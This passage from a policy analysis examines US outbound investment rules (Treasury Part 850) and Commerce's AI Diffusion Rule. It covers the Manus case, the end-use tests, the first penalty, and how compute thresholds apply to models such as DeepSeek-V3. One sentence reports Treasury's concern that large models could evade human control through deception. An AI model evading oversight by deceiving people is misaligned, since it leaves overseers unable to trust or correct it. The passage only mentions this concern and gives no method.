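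Manus was plainly an AI system under the second part of the definition, so the wrapper argument depended on Note 2. The argument is strong for the parts of the product that sent requests to Anthropic's Claude, because sending requests to a model does not alter it. But according to Semafor, Manus also fine-tuned some of the models it used. These were presumably open-weight models such as Alibaba's. Since Manus sold its service to the public, the fine-tuning could not be exempt under Note 3. If the fine-tuning was substantive, Manus had to count the compute of the original models, and the investment may well have been notifiable.

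The lawyers argued that Manus did not advance AI in China, and critics could answer that its chief scientist had written of the agent's "emergent capabilities", but neither claim is relevant to the rule's tests. Malay Mail (2025) reported in July that Manus denied developing large language models. That denial did not settle whether Manus had developed an AI system, because a company can do so by modifying a model it did not create. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who wanted a wider law, said that Manus was developing "militarized artificial intelligence", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The rule would have prohibited the investment at any level of compute if the system had been developed for military use, but press accounts describe a general-purpose agent.

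The location argument looks weaker. Butterfly Effect's parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it stored its data outside China with Western cloud providers. The rule does not consider where a company stores its data. Its criteria are incorporation, headquarters, ownership and principal place of business, which Part 850 defines as the place where management directs the company. BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*, a think-tank briefing, describes the company at the time as based in Beijing and Wuhan. Even if the Cayman parent met none of the criteria, it could still have been covered through its Chinese business if that business was itself developing a covered system.

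Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025 and cut its staff in China from 120 to 40. Its leaders had discussed a headquarters outside China some time before the move, as Osawa reported soon after the Benchmark deal in *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal*. According to a later Semafor article, the company moved almost immediately after the Treasury raised its questions. The move could not have changed the status of Benchmark's investment, because the rule applies to a target as it was at the time of the deal.

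Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, a research note of October 2026, wrongly places the company's move to Singapore before the funding round. The round came first, as Fortune (2026) also reports. The note says the Treasury "struggled" to justify reviewing an investment in a company that had already moved, and suggests that the wider definition of "principal place of business" proposed in 2026 is meant to prevent the same difficulty. As its source for the struggle, the note links to Semafor's first report, which described an inquiry that Benchmark had not yet answered.

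The Treasury has announced no finding or penalty, so nobody outside the department and Benchmark knows whether it accepted the lawyers' arguments. Manus's ownership then changed several times for other reasons. In December 2025, Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that a Meta spokesperson promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. The Treasury's draft rule had included an exception for buyouts of Chinese owners, which would fit a purchase of this kind.

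On 27 April 2026, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Morgan Lewis explains that the commission disregarded the offshore companies and considered where engineers had developed the technology. The firm writes that before the order, investors had a reasonable argument that a Chinese start-up which had fully moved abroad was no longer a covered foreign person. US officials could now answer that China still claims authority over such a company.

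Part 850 gives that answer only limited support. Its criteria do not include the origin of a company's technology. It does cover companies whose management the Chinese government can direct through shares, contracts "or otherwise", and officials might argue that "or otherwise" includes the Manus order. But a power to block a sale is considerably weaker than a power to run the company, and the United States claims similar powers over foreign purchases of American firms.

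Benchmark appears to have kept its profit, as The Information reported that it had already paid out the sale proceeds to its own investors when China intervened. In August 2026 a group that included Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, all earlier backers of Manus, bought the company from Meta for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that Benchmark did not join the group and that Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake, becoming the largest shareholder.

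On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) that the company was hiring in Beijing while keeping its overseas headquarters in Singapore. It quoted a person close to the deal as saying that Chinese capital now dominates the company's ownership. If Chinese shareholders hold at least half, Butterfly Effect is a person of a country of concern wherever it puts its headquarters. An American fund wanting to invest today would still have to decide whether the company's fine-tuning counts as development.

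## Military, surveillance and other end uses in the Treasury rule

An investor who concludes that a Chinese company develops an AI system must then find out what the system is for. Part 850 imposes duties on investors for certain end uses, however little computing power was used to train the system, so an investment can be illegal even if the model was trained on a single desktop computer.

### The listed end uses

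Section 850.224 of the rule sets out which investments are prohibited, and section 850.217 sets out which ones US persons must report. The table below lists their end-use tests for AI.

| End use | Prohibited if | Notifiable if |
|---|---|---|
| Military | The system's design is exclusively for this use, or the developer intends this use | The system's design is for this use, but not exclusively |
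| Government intelligence or mass surveillance | The system's design is exclusively for this use, or the developer intends this use | The system's design is for this use, but not exclusively |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robotic systems | (no prohibition on this ground) | The developer intends this use |

The rule's examples of military use include weapons targeting, target identification, combat simulation, control of military vehicles or weapons, military decision-making, weapons design (including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), and the logistics and maintenance of combat systems. Because maintenance is included, a program that predicts when a tank's engine will need servicing has a military end use, even though a haulage company could use much the same program for its lorries.

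The rule's examples for intelligence and mass surveillance are product features: mining text, audio or video; image recognition; location tracking; and hidden listening devices. All but the last are common in civilian software. The rule presents them as ways a system might serve a surveillance purpose, so image recognition alone does not make a photo app a surveillance system. The phrase "government intelligence or mass-surveillance end use" leaves unclear whether a government must be doing the surveillance, so it might or might not cover a private company that tracks every shopper through a chain of malls.

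The remaining four uses have large civilian markets, which presumably explains why Treasury asked only for a report. Digital forensics means recovering evidence from phones and computers. "Cybersecurity applications" is a broad category that arguably includes a spam filter sold as protection against fraudulent emails.

### Design and intention

"Designed to be exclusively used for" is the narrowest of the three phrases in the tests. It describes a system with no other purpose, such as missile guidance software. When Treasury first outlined the programme in August 2023, it proposed to rely on this phrase for the prohibition and asked whether "primarily" would be better than "exclusively". A developer can easily avoid a test of exclusive design by adding a civilian function.

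The prohibition also covers a system that its developer intends for both military and civilian use. If a company plans to sell a navigation system to farmers and the army, the prohibition applies even if 95 per cent of the customers are farmers, because the rule sets no minimum military share of sales or users.

The phrase "designed to be used for" in the notifiable tier is harder to interpret. It applies to systems that are designed for military or surveillance use, but not exclusively, and are not covered by the prohibition. The prohibition covers any system that its developer intends for such use, and companies rarely design a product for a purpose they do not intend.

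The phrase makes more sense if "designed" refers to the product's features and "intended" to the company's plans. A camera system might include watch lists and the ability to follow one face across a city, while its developer insists that it has no plans to sell to the security services. Treasury could then require a report because of those features, without having to prove what the company was planning. *What the Outbound Investment Security Program (OISP) and COINS Act Mean*, a guide from the compliance-data vendor Kharon, describes this group as systems that "could serve" military, intelligence or surveillance uses. That is broader than the regulation's wording, because almost any capable language model could serve an army in some way, but few developers design one for that purpose.

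Only the developer's intention counts. The 2024 draft, as Treasury summarised it, referred to systems "intended to be used for" certain purposes without saying who had to intend them. The final text specifies the covered foreign person, meaning the Chinese company that develops the system. An investor's hopes or a customer's plans for the product do not count, though they can be evidence of the developer's intention. A company that bids for army contracts or advertises at police trade fairs will have trouble denying that it intends its product for those customers. An investor who missed such evidence may also have had "reason to know" of it.

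### Face recognition, warehouse robots and a chatbot

A hypothetical company in Hangzhou sells one face-recognition system to shops, which use it to take payments, and to police forces. It did not design the system exclusively for surveillance, so whether Americans may invest depends on what it expects the police to do with it. If it sells them the means to identify everyone who passes the city's cameras, it intends a mass-surveillance use and Americans may not invest, even though it also sells the system to shops. If the police only compare photographs of suspects with custody records, the company could argue that this is ordinary detective work, and the rule has no definition of mass surveillance that would settle the question.

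The company might instead sell only to shops, and a distributor might resell the system to the police without the company's knowledge. The company would then not intend the police use, though features such as watch lists could still make the system notifiable. A plain payment system would meet neither end-use test. The 2023 outline was stricter because it listed facial recognition itself as a notifiable use. BIS put SenseTime and Megvii, two of China's leading face-recognition companies, on its Entity List in October 2019. As long as they stay there, deals with them that would otherwise only be notifiable are prohibited.

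An American who invests in the developer of a controller for warehouse robots must report the deal, because the developer intends the system to control robots. This is true even if the robots only carry boxes and the model is tiny. It is debatable whether a vision model "controls" anything if it only locates parcels and passes their positions to a conventional program that moves the arm. If the developer later offers the controller to the army for moving ammunition, it intends a military use, and further American investment becomes illegal.

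The third company had trained a general chatbot with 5 × 10^24 operations and had no military customers in mind when the American fund invested. The end-use tests did not apply, but the fund had to report the deal because the model's training compute was above 10^23 operations. An army later started using the chatbot to draft reports and plan supplies. That use does not make the investment prohibited, and the duty to report facts learned after closing does not apply because the use had not begun when the deal closed.

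If the developer responds to the army's interest by building a version for military planning, it now develops a system that it intends for military use, so the fund can keep its shares but cannot buy more. Under the definitions that U.S. Treasury (2024) adopted, buying a convertible loan and later converting it into shares can be two separate covered transactions, and the investor must assess each one. A fund that lent money to the chatbot company in 2025 could therefore be barred from converting the loan in 2026.

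### Objections to the tests

The U.S. Department of the Treasury received more than 40 letters on the 2024 draft rule. Several commenters asked for clearer definitions, and others wanted the rule to be no more burdensome than its aims required. Treasury said its detailed definitions were meant to limit coverage and help investors comply, while avoiding loopholes that would defeat the order's purpose. Clarity and avoiding loopholes are in tension here, because a precise list of military products would be easy to apply but also easy to design around.

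Dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses, are the main difficulty. Treasury did not exempt them. It refused to exempt medical systems because a civilian use does not rule out a military one, and the same reasoning applies to dual-use products generally. But Treasury did limit the prohibition. A product's usefulness to an army is not enough to trigger it; the developer must intend the military use or have designed the product exclusively for that use.

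Treasury left several of the most important terms undefined, including "military end use", "mass-surveillance end use" and "control of robotic systems". Some commenters on the 2023 outline had asked the department to align the programme with other government rules where possible. The EAR already defined "military end use", based on items on munitions lists and on making, operating and maintaining them. Part 850 uses its own examples instead.

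"Control of robotic systems" is the vaguest of the terms in practice. Its ordinary meaning could include the software in a vacuum cleaner, a surgical robot, a delivery drone or a self-driving car. Few of these threaten anyone's security, so an investor in a Chinese maker of vacuum cleaners might reasonably question the need to report the investment. Treasury can answer that investors only have to report, and that the same control methods can work in civilian and armed drones. These are fair reasons to require reporting, though they would be weaker grounds for a ban.

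### About 100 reports and one penalty

Despite the breadth of these end uses, the U.S. Department of the Treasury counted only about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or fewer than five a month. That total includes semiconductor deals.

The number is hard to interpret. American investors may have made few such deals, and some probably dropped investments they would have had to report. Others may not have known about the duty to report, or may have decided that their target fell outside it. The number also does not measure how well the prohibited tier works, because an investor who obeys a prohibition has nothing to report.

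In July 2026, Treasury imposed the programme's first civil penalty, $200,000, on Amidi, LLC, for failing to report a deal. Amidi is the parent of the organisation that does business as Plug and Play Tech Center. Treasury announced the penalty on 7 October. According to Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had invested about $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix, on 19 April 2025. A US parent must report a deal by a foreign entity it controls if it would have had to report the same deal as its own, so Amidi had until 19 May 2025 to file.

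The case came from Treasury's own monitoring of the market, and the department had been asking investors questions for some time. By May 2025 the law firm Cooley had told clients, in *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025), that enforcement had begun.

Amidi paid a penalty more than twice the size of the investment. According to Kharon, the maximum penalty is the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. Twice the value of this deal was about $185,000, so the maximum was $377,700, and Amidi paid a little over half of that. Treasury did not explain how it arrived at the amount. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* lists the factors that affect a penalty and stresses the value of prompt disclosure by the investor.

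In its announcement, as Newsroom America reported it, Treasury did not identify which part of the AI definition applied. It described Noematrix as a developer of artificial intelligence, robotics and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a physical machine. Since the violation was a failure to notify, Treasury evidently did not treat the deal as prohibited, which makes a finding of military or surveillance intent very unlikely.

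Control of robotic systems is the end use that best fits Noematrix's products. 方 (2026), in *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on the South China Morning Post, describes them as models and software that let robots understand their surroundings and carry out physical tasks in areas including logistics, household services and food processing. The compute test could also have applied. If Noematrix built its robot models on a large open-weight model, the compute used to train that original model would count towards Noematrix's total, which might then exceed 10^23 operations.

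### What a test of purpose catches and misses

The Amidi case suggests that end-use tests can be easier for investors to apply than tests based on training compute. An investor can usually learn from a company's website that it makes software for robots, but the size of its training runs may be secret.

End-use tests also apply to small specialised models that no workable compute threshold would include. For example, a face-recognition model that needs 7 × 10^10 operations per image would use 7 × 10^19 operations to process a billion images in training, less than a thousandth of the notification threshold. Such a model could help a government track its citizens around a city. A threshold low enough to include it would also include a great many harmless models. Better training methods do not weaken an end-use test either, because the test still covers a targeting system if its developer finds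 a way to train it with half the computing.

End-use tests are hard to apply to early investments because investors often fund young companies before anyone, including the founders, knows who the customers will be. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, whose developers can truthfully say that they intend no particular use. Part 850 uses compute thresholds to cover large general-purpose models.

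Relying on the developer's intention also fits poorly with the U.S. Department of the Treasury's reasons for restricting investment in China. Treasury argued that the risk is greatest where a government seeks to compel private companies to hand over technology to its military and intelligence services. If so, a developer's peaceful plans offer limited reassurance, because the developer may not get to decide how the technology is used.

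A small model whose later uses are uncertain can fall outside both kinds of test. A start-up might use 10^21 operations to train a model that estimates crop yields from satellite photographs. If an American fund invested after a careful inquiry found no other planned uses, it would have nothing to report. If the start-up adapted the model two years later to find missile launchers for the army, the fund would be barred from investing more, but Part 850 would not require it to sell the shares it already held.

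## Why the agencies chose their compute thresholds

Both departments relied on training compute to decide which general-purpose models to cover, and their rules contain four thresholds.

| Rule | AI systems | Training compute | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, Part 850 | Any system that the prohibition does not already cover | More than 10^23 operations | Americans who invest in the Chinese developer must notify Treasury |
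| Treasury, Part 850 | Systems trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^24 operations | Americans may not invest in the Chinese developer |
| Treasury, Part 850 | Any system | More than 10^25 operations | Americans may not invest in the Chinese developer |
| Commerce, AI Diffusion Rule | Closed-weight models | 10^26 operations or more | Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad |

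The highest threshold, 10^26 operations, is a thousand times the lowest, 10^23. A developer with enough chips to reach the highest in nine months would pass the lowest in under seven hours.

Each department looked at the models that already existed and picked a power of ten that divided them roughly where it wanted the legal duty to begin. Neither department, in explaining its numbers, gave a measurement of the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

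### What Treasury proposed and what commenters wanted

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's August 2023 outline defined covered AI systems by end use alone. Some commenters recommended adding the most advanced general models and identifying them by technical measures. Treasury adopted the idea in its July 2024 draft rule and offered several possible compute thresholds for each tier.

| Tier | Levels in the draft | Requests from commenters | Level chosen |
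|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 | Nobody stated a preference among the three | 10^23 |
| Prohibition, any system | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 | Several asked for 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Prohibition, mainly biological data | 10^23 or 10^24 | One asked for 10^24, one for notification only, and one for separate regulations | 10^24 |

In the draft, Treasury said it feared that large general models might help people design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It also feared that they might speed up military decisions and make them more accurate.

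Treasury knew in 2024 that a count of operations could miss some capable systems. It asked whether the definition should account for specialised models that need less compute because their training data are very good, and for models that someone could retrain to remove their safety features. It also asked about other techniques that improve performance, such as "chain of thought", in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The final thresholds make no adjustment for any of these.

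Commenters disagreed about using compute as the measure. One was uneasy about judging risk by floating-point operations per second, although the draft counted total operations. Another thought compute was easier to administer than the other criteria, despite its limitations. The U.S. Department of the Treasury considered other measures of capability and kept compute, partly for consistency with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI.

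That October 2023 order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. The commenters who asked Treasury for a prohibition at 10^26 wanted it to match the order. They also argued that this threshold was more likely to identify the systems that pose an acute threat. One pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already been trained with about 10^25 operations. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released for anyone to download in July 2024.

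Treasury chose 10^25 anyway. It said it had weighed the comments, advice from government experts, the order's thresholds and the reasons for them, forecasts of computing power, and the number, nature and origin of known models at each power of ten from 10^23 to 10^26. It concluded that its prohibition thresholds covered a number of models from China whose scale and capability mattered for national security.

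A threshold of 10^26 operations would probably have covered no Chinese system known at the time, which may be the main reason Treasury rejected it. But Treasury did not name the Chinese models above 10^25 or say how many there were, so outsiders cannot check how well the threshold separates them from less worrying models. Some commenters had asked for a clear rationale, but Treasury gave only a thin one, listing factors without weighting them.

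A better argument for a low threshold is that Part 850 does not force investors to sell lawful holdings. If Treasury had chosen 10^26, American investors could have bought stakes in the leading Chinese developers before they reached the threshold, and kept those stakes afterward.

### Why the notification threshold took the lowest level

Treasury wanted notifications so that it could learn how much American money was going into these technologies and which kinds of company were receiving it. Officials could then decide whether to use existing powers or create new ones. For that purpose, it is better to collect some reports about harmless companies than to miss important ones. Reporting a harmless deal takes an investor some time, whereas a ban would stop the deal.

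Treasury set its threshold at 10^23 operations after looking at how many publicly known Chinese models that level would cover. It described systems just above the threshold as the lower end, in scale and capability, of the large models that developers had released. A hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, would just pass the threshold and could run on a good desktop computer.

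Counting models is a sensible way to set a reporting threshold, since the aim is to receive a useful number of reports, but it is a weaker basis for claims about danger. Treasury made such a claim when a commenter asked it to avoid harming investment in healthcare, education and agriculture. It replied that exemptions by sector would undermine the programme, because any system above 10^23 operations had a level of sophistication that "could contribute" to military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. That argument is just about adequate for a duty to report, although a model of that size that advises farmers on irrigation could contribute to those capabilities only remotely.

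Treasury also suggested that the threshold would sometimes save investors from judging what a system's developer had designed it for. If a start-up's model was trained with 10^24 operations, the investor knows that the deal is at least notifiable, whatever the model's purpose. But the investor must still find out whether the developer intends a military or surveillance use, because that would make the deal illegal.

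### The lower threshold for biological models

Biological sequence data are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. A model can learn the patterns in them much as a language model learns the patterns in text, and then predict what a protein does or generate a new one. A chatbot whose training data include thousands of biology papers is still trained mainly on ordinary text, so the general threshold applies to it.

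Biological models need less compute than general language models because they do a narrower job and have less data to learn from. DNA has four letters, proteins are mostly built from twenty amino acids, and a protein model does not have to learn history, programming or several human languages. ESM3, one of the largest biological models of its time, took about 10^24 operations to train, according to EvolutionaryScale, the American company that announced it in June 2024. That is a tenth of Treasury's general prohibition threshold. With a single threshold for all models, Treasury would have had to either miss the most advanced biological models or ban investment in many ordinary language models.

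Treasury was concerned about the design of biological weapons. Its draft stated that biological models trained with more than 10^23 or 10^24 operations could enable "biotechnology applications of concern", and Treasury asked for comment on both levels.

One commenter argued that Treasury should only require notification of investments in biological models, rather than prohibit them. The commenter wrote that the relationship between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive, that life scientists commonly publish their models openly, and that reports would help the government understand the field. The first point is serious, since a small model trained on dangerous viruses may be more worrying than a large one trained on plant genomes. Treasury had itself asked in the draft whether notification would be more suitable. It kept the prohibition and answered with the same list of factors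 that it gave for the general threshold.

Treasury chose the higher of its two levels for the biological prohibition, 10^24 operations. That left biological models trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 operations notifiable under the general threshold. If Treasury had set the prohibition at 10^23, a biological model would have gone straight from no compute-based duty to a ban.

The word "primarily" weakens the threshold for systems trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Treasury's explanation does not define the phrase. It most naturally means more than half, but it is unclear how the share should be measured. Suppose a Chinese company uses 2 × 10^24 operations to train a model on data in which 60 per cent of the tokens are protein sequences. Americans may not invest in the company. If it adds just over a fifth more training data, all of it ordinary text, sequences fall below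 half of the tokens. Compute rises to about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, but Americans may now invest if they notify Treasury, unless an end-use test applies.

The phrase is also unclear for models trained in stages. A developer might train a general model on text with 7 × 10^24 operations and then on DNA with another 1.5 × 10^24. On one reading, the biological threshold does not apply, because most of the training did not use sequence data. On another, it applies because the second stage alone used more than 10^24 operations on sequences. The second reading fits the threshold's purpose better, since training on text does not make the model any less capable with DNA.

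### Commerce's reasons for 10^26

The Commerce threshold is the same as the general reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, probably not by coincidence. But in its overview of the new control, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the order only for its definition of model weights. The bureau gave other reasons for the threshold.

BIS cited evidence compiled by AI researchers to support its use of training compute as a proxy for performance. Researchers disagreed about whether developers should use extra compute for more parameters or more data, but according to BIS, they generally agreed that more compute produces a better model for a given architecture. Developers of advanced models also fix a "compute budget" before training begins. Although BIS did not spell this out, a practical advantage is that a company can know before training whether its model will pass a compute threshold,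 but cannot know how the finished model will score on a test.

BIS set its compute threshold to separate existing models from the next generation. It considered existing models too widely stored and too easily replaced by foreign ones to control, though it granted that some of them had "shown concerning capabilities". It expected the next generation to be markedly more dangerous, and reported that technical experts from across the government agreed.

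BIS did not name the models on either side of the threshold. But it called models trained with 10^26 operations the "next generation", so it evidently thought that most or all closed models in use in January 2025 were below the threshold, as all known open ones were. The control was therefore aimed mainly at models that companies were about to release. BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models several-fold each year. A model trained with three times the compute of the largest Llama 3.1 model would have passed 10^26 operations.

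Leaving existing models uncontrolled was consistent with the Export Control Reform Act, which directs BIS to focus on core technologies that could pose a serious threat and to preserve American leadership in technology. A threshold of 10^25 would have required companies to seek licences, or meet the conditions of an exception, for models they were already running on servers abroad. With a threshold of 10^26, BIS expected the vast majority of trade in AI to continue as before.

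The argument that controls on smaller models would be futile is stronger for open models than for closed ones. Even if a closed model is stored in Ireland and Singapore, a hostile government still has to steal it if the developer controls both sites. The availability of comparable foreign models is the better reason to think controls on closed models would be futile, because it would make the theft less worthwhile.

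The claim about the next generation is harder to assess because BIS was making a prediction about models that mostly did not exist yet, and it published no test results showing why the danger should increase sharply at 10^26 rather than at, say, 4 × 10^25. The threshold was at least convenient for companies, because it was a round number they already knew from the 2023 order.

### Why the two departments' lines are ten times apart

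Treasury published its final rule in November 2024, two months before the AI Diffusion Rule. It had consulted the Commerce Department about its technical thresholds, so the gap was probably not an oversight. When a commenter asked Treasury to base its AI definition on the export-control rules, Treasury replied that the investment programme had a different purpose, which was to stop a country of concern from developing sensitive technologies. Treasury said this could require restricting companies whose technology was less advanced than anything on the export-control list.

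An export control on model weights keeps a finished American model away from people who have nothing as good. It achieves little if they already have an equivalent, so its threshold should be near the most advanced models in the world. An investment restriction concerns companies that are still trying to catch up, so its threshold should be lower. If it applied only to Chinese companies that had already matched the leading American ones, it would take effect after American money and advice had helped them do so.

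A low threshold would also have wider effects under the weight control than under Treasury's rule. The weight control applied to exports to every country, so lowering its threshold to 10^25 would have affected American companies' business with customers in Brazil or India. Treasury's threshold affects only investments connected with China.

These arguments explain why Treasury's threshold should be lower, but not why it should be lower by a factor of ten, and neither department offered a calculation.

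The two accounts of danger also conflict. Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each have a closed model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Americans may not invest in the Chinese company, because Treasury regards developing such a model as a "particularly acute" threat. Yet the AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights would not have barred the American company from sending its model to Shanghai, though other export rules, such as those on military users, might have.

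BIS could reply that Chinese companies could get a similar model elsewhere, but such wide availability would make it harder to justify banning investment in a company for making another one. The most convincing justification is that the investment helps the company with its next model. On this view, training a model with 10^25 operations is a sign that a company has the staff, chips and methods to approach the most advanced developers, and what the existing model can do matters less. That would fit Treasury's emphasis on the managerial help and contacts that come with American money. The draft made a different argument, about the harm that models above the proposed thresholds could themselves enable.

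Biological models are the hardest case for the theory that the thresholds differ because the agencies had different targets. BIS warned that a model trained on biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons, but it applied the same threshold of 10^26 operations to these models as to any other. A company could therefore have exported a closed biological model trained with 10^25 operations without needing a licence under the new entry. Treasury banned investment in Chinese developers of biological models at a threshold of 10^24. Someone who wants a biological weapon would surely gain more from a finished model than a Chinese laboratory gains from an American shareholder. The open availability of many life-science models, which BIS might have cited in reply, would not justify leaving out better closed ones.

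The gap could also have widened over time, because the Commerce threshold was to rise as open-weight models improved, while Treasury's stays fixed until the department changes it. If a Chinese company had published a model that raised the Commerce threshold to 3 × 10^26, American exporters would have needed fewer licences, but the Chinese company would have remained closed to American investors.

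### Powers to change the numbers

Part 850 instructs the Treasury Secretary to assess periodically whether the thresholds still address threats to national security. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and, where appropriate, other departments, and may update the thresholds "through public notice". The instruction sets no interval between assessments.

Three commenters warned that the thresholds would need to change as AI developed. One wanted Treasury to seek public comment on each update and protect people who had invested before it. Treasury agreed that the thresholds would probably have to change, and did not expect to apply new ones to past investments. It also promised to watch for better ways to measure capability.

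Treasury put off deciding whether to set a threshold for computing clusters as well. A commenter had proposed banning investment in the clusters that developers need to train the most advanced models, and suggested identifying them by their maximum computing capacity and by network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. This test would cover a company before it had trained anything. Treasury said it would consider the idea in future updates, but needed more time to work out how to avoid affecting clusters for ordinary commercial use.

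Treasury did not change its compute thresholds in 2025. All three that took effect on 2 January of that year are still in Part 850.

BIS could revise its compute threshold without a special clause, because it had created the control with an interim final rule and could amend it with another. It invited comments until 15 May 2025 and promised to consider alternatives to compute if better measures appeared.

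The effective threshold could also rise without a new rule as open models advanced, but progress in closed models had no effect on it. If closed models had advanced quickly while open ones stood still, the control would have covered more models every year. *New AI export controls have leaked*, an article in the AI-policy newsletter Transformer, described the rising threshold as a way of keeping up with progress in AI, which is only partly right.

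BIS set no timetable for raising the 10^26 threshold, but it did schedule increases to another limit in the same rule. That limit restricted how much computing power certain approved data-centre companies could install in each country, measured in "total processing performance", a figure for chip speed that can be added up across a data centre. It was to rise eightfold, from 633 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS had calculated these limits to stay about a year behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models.

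BIS never revised the threshold before it stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. It promised a replacement at the time, according to Morrison Foerster. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still described a plan to rescind only "portions" of the rule's changes. BIS did not send its follow-up rule to the White House budget office for review until February 2026.

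## How the compute thresholds apply to real models

To apply Treasury's compute tests, an investor needs to know how many parameters a model uses on each token and how many tokens its developer trained it on. Some developers publish both numbers, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model it released in December 2024, days before Part 850 took effect.

### DeepSeek-V3 step by step

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and its main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

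6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The DeepSeek model's total training compute is 33 times Treasury's notification threshold and a third of its general prohibition threshold. On compute alone, an American who bought a stake in DeepSeek would have had to report the deal but could have completed it. The total is about a thirtieth of the Commerce threshold, but Commerce's control would not have covered the model even above that threshold, because DeepSeek published the weights.

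The formula leaves out some of the training computation. DeepSeek reports using about 2,664,000 chip-hours for the main run, then 119,000 to train the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 to train it to give better answers. If the chips worked at the same rate throughout, the later stages added less than 5 per cent, bringing the total to about 3.4 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict tokens beyond the next one, which took some extra computation. Both corrections are far smaller than the tripling that would have made the investment illegal.

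The chip-hours also provide a rough check on the estimate. The main run took 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which has a maximum of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit ones. Large training runs commonly achieve roughly this fraction of the maximum, so the figures are consistent with each other, although they all come from the same company.

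### Eight more models

The same method works for several other models. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (2025) lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

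The remaining figures in the table come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models, with the Grok 4 figure taken from its later data. The investment rule restricts deals with covered foreign persons, so for that rule the American models only illustrate how Treasury's compute tests would treat a Chinese company with the same model.

| Model | Developer | Training operations | Treasury's compute tests | Commerce's 10^26 threshold |
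|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, China | 3.0 × 10^24 | Notifiable | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 3.3 × 10^24 | Notifiable | Below |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba, China | 7.9 × 10^24 | Notifiable | Below |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei, China | 1.1 × 10^25 | Prohibited | Below |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance, China | 2.5 × 10^25 | Prohibited | Below |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute, US | 2.2 × 10^24 | Illustration: prohibited as a biological model | Below |
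| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 3.8 × 10^25 | Illustration: prohibited | Below |
| Grok-3 | xAI, US | 4.6 × 10^26 | Illustration: prohibited | Above |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | About 5 × 10^26 | Illustration: prohibited | Above |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Huawei's Pangu Ultra fall into different tiers despite using similar amounts of compute. Qwen2.5 72B would have needed about 27 per cent more to cross the prohibition threshold, which Pangu Ultra exceeded by roughly 10 per cent. Crossing the threshold makes no legal difference for Huawei, because the company is on BIS's Entity List and Americans may not invest in a listed company that develops any covered AI system.

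Llama's training compute can count toward a Chinese company's legal total even though Meta is American. If a start-up in Chengdu substantively modifies Llama 3.1 405B and sells the result, its total starts at the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama, so Americans may not invest in it, however little compute its own training used. If it builds on DeepSeek-V3 instead, its American investors only have to file a report, although DeepSeek-V3 does better than Llama on many tests.

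Evo 2 shows the effect of the lower threshold for biological models. Under the general thresholds, US investment in a Chinese version would be notifiable. Under the lower threshold it would be prohibited, because the model's training data consist of genetic sequences and so clearly meet the "primarily" requirement.

Grok-3 would have been an early test of the Commerce control. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, and kept the weights closed. If BIS had begun enforcing the rule that May, xAI would have needed a licence or an exception to copy the weights to a server abroad.

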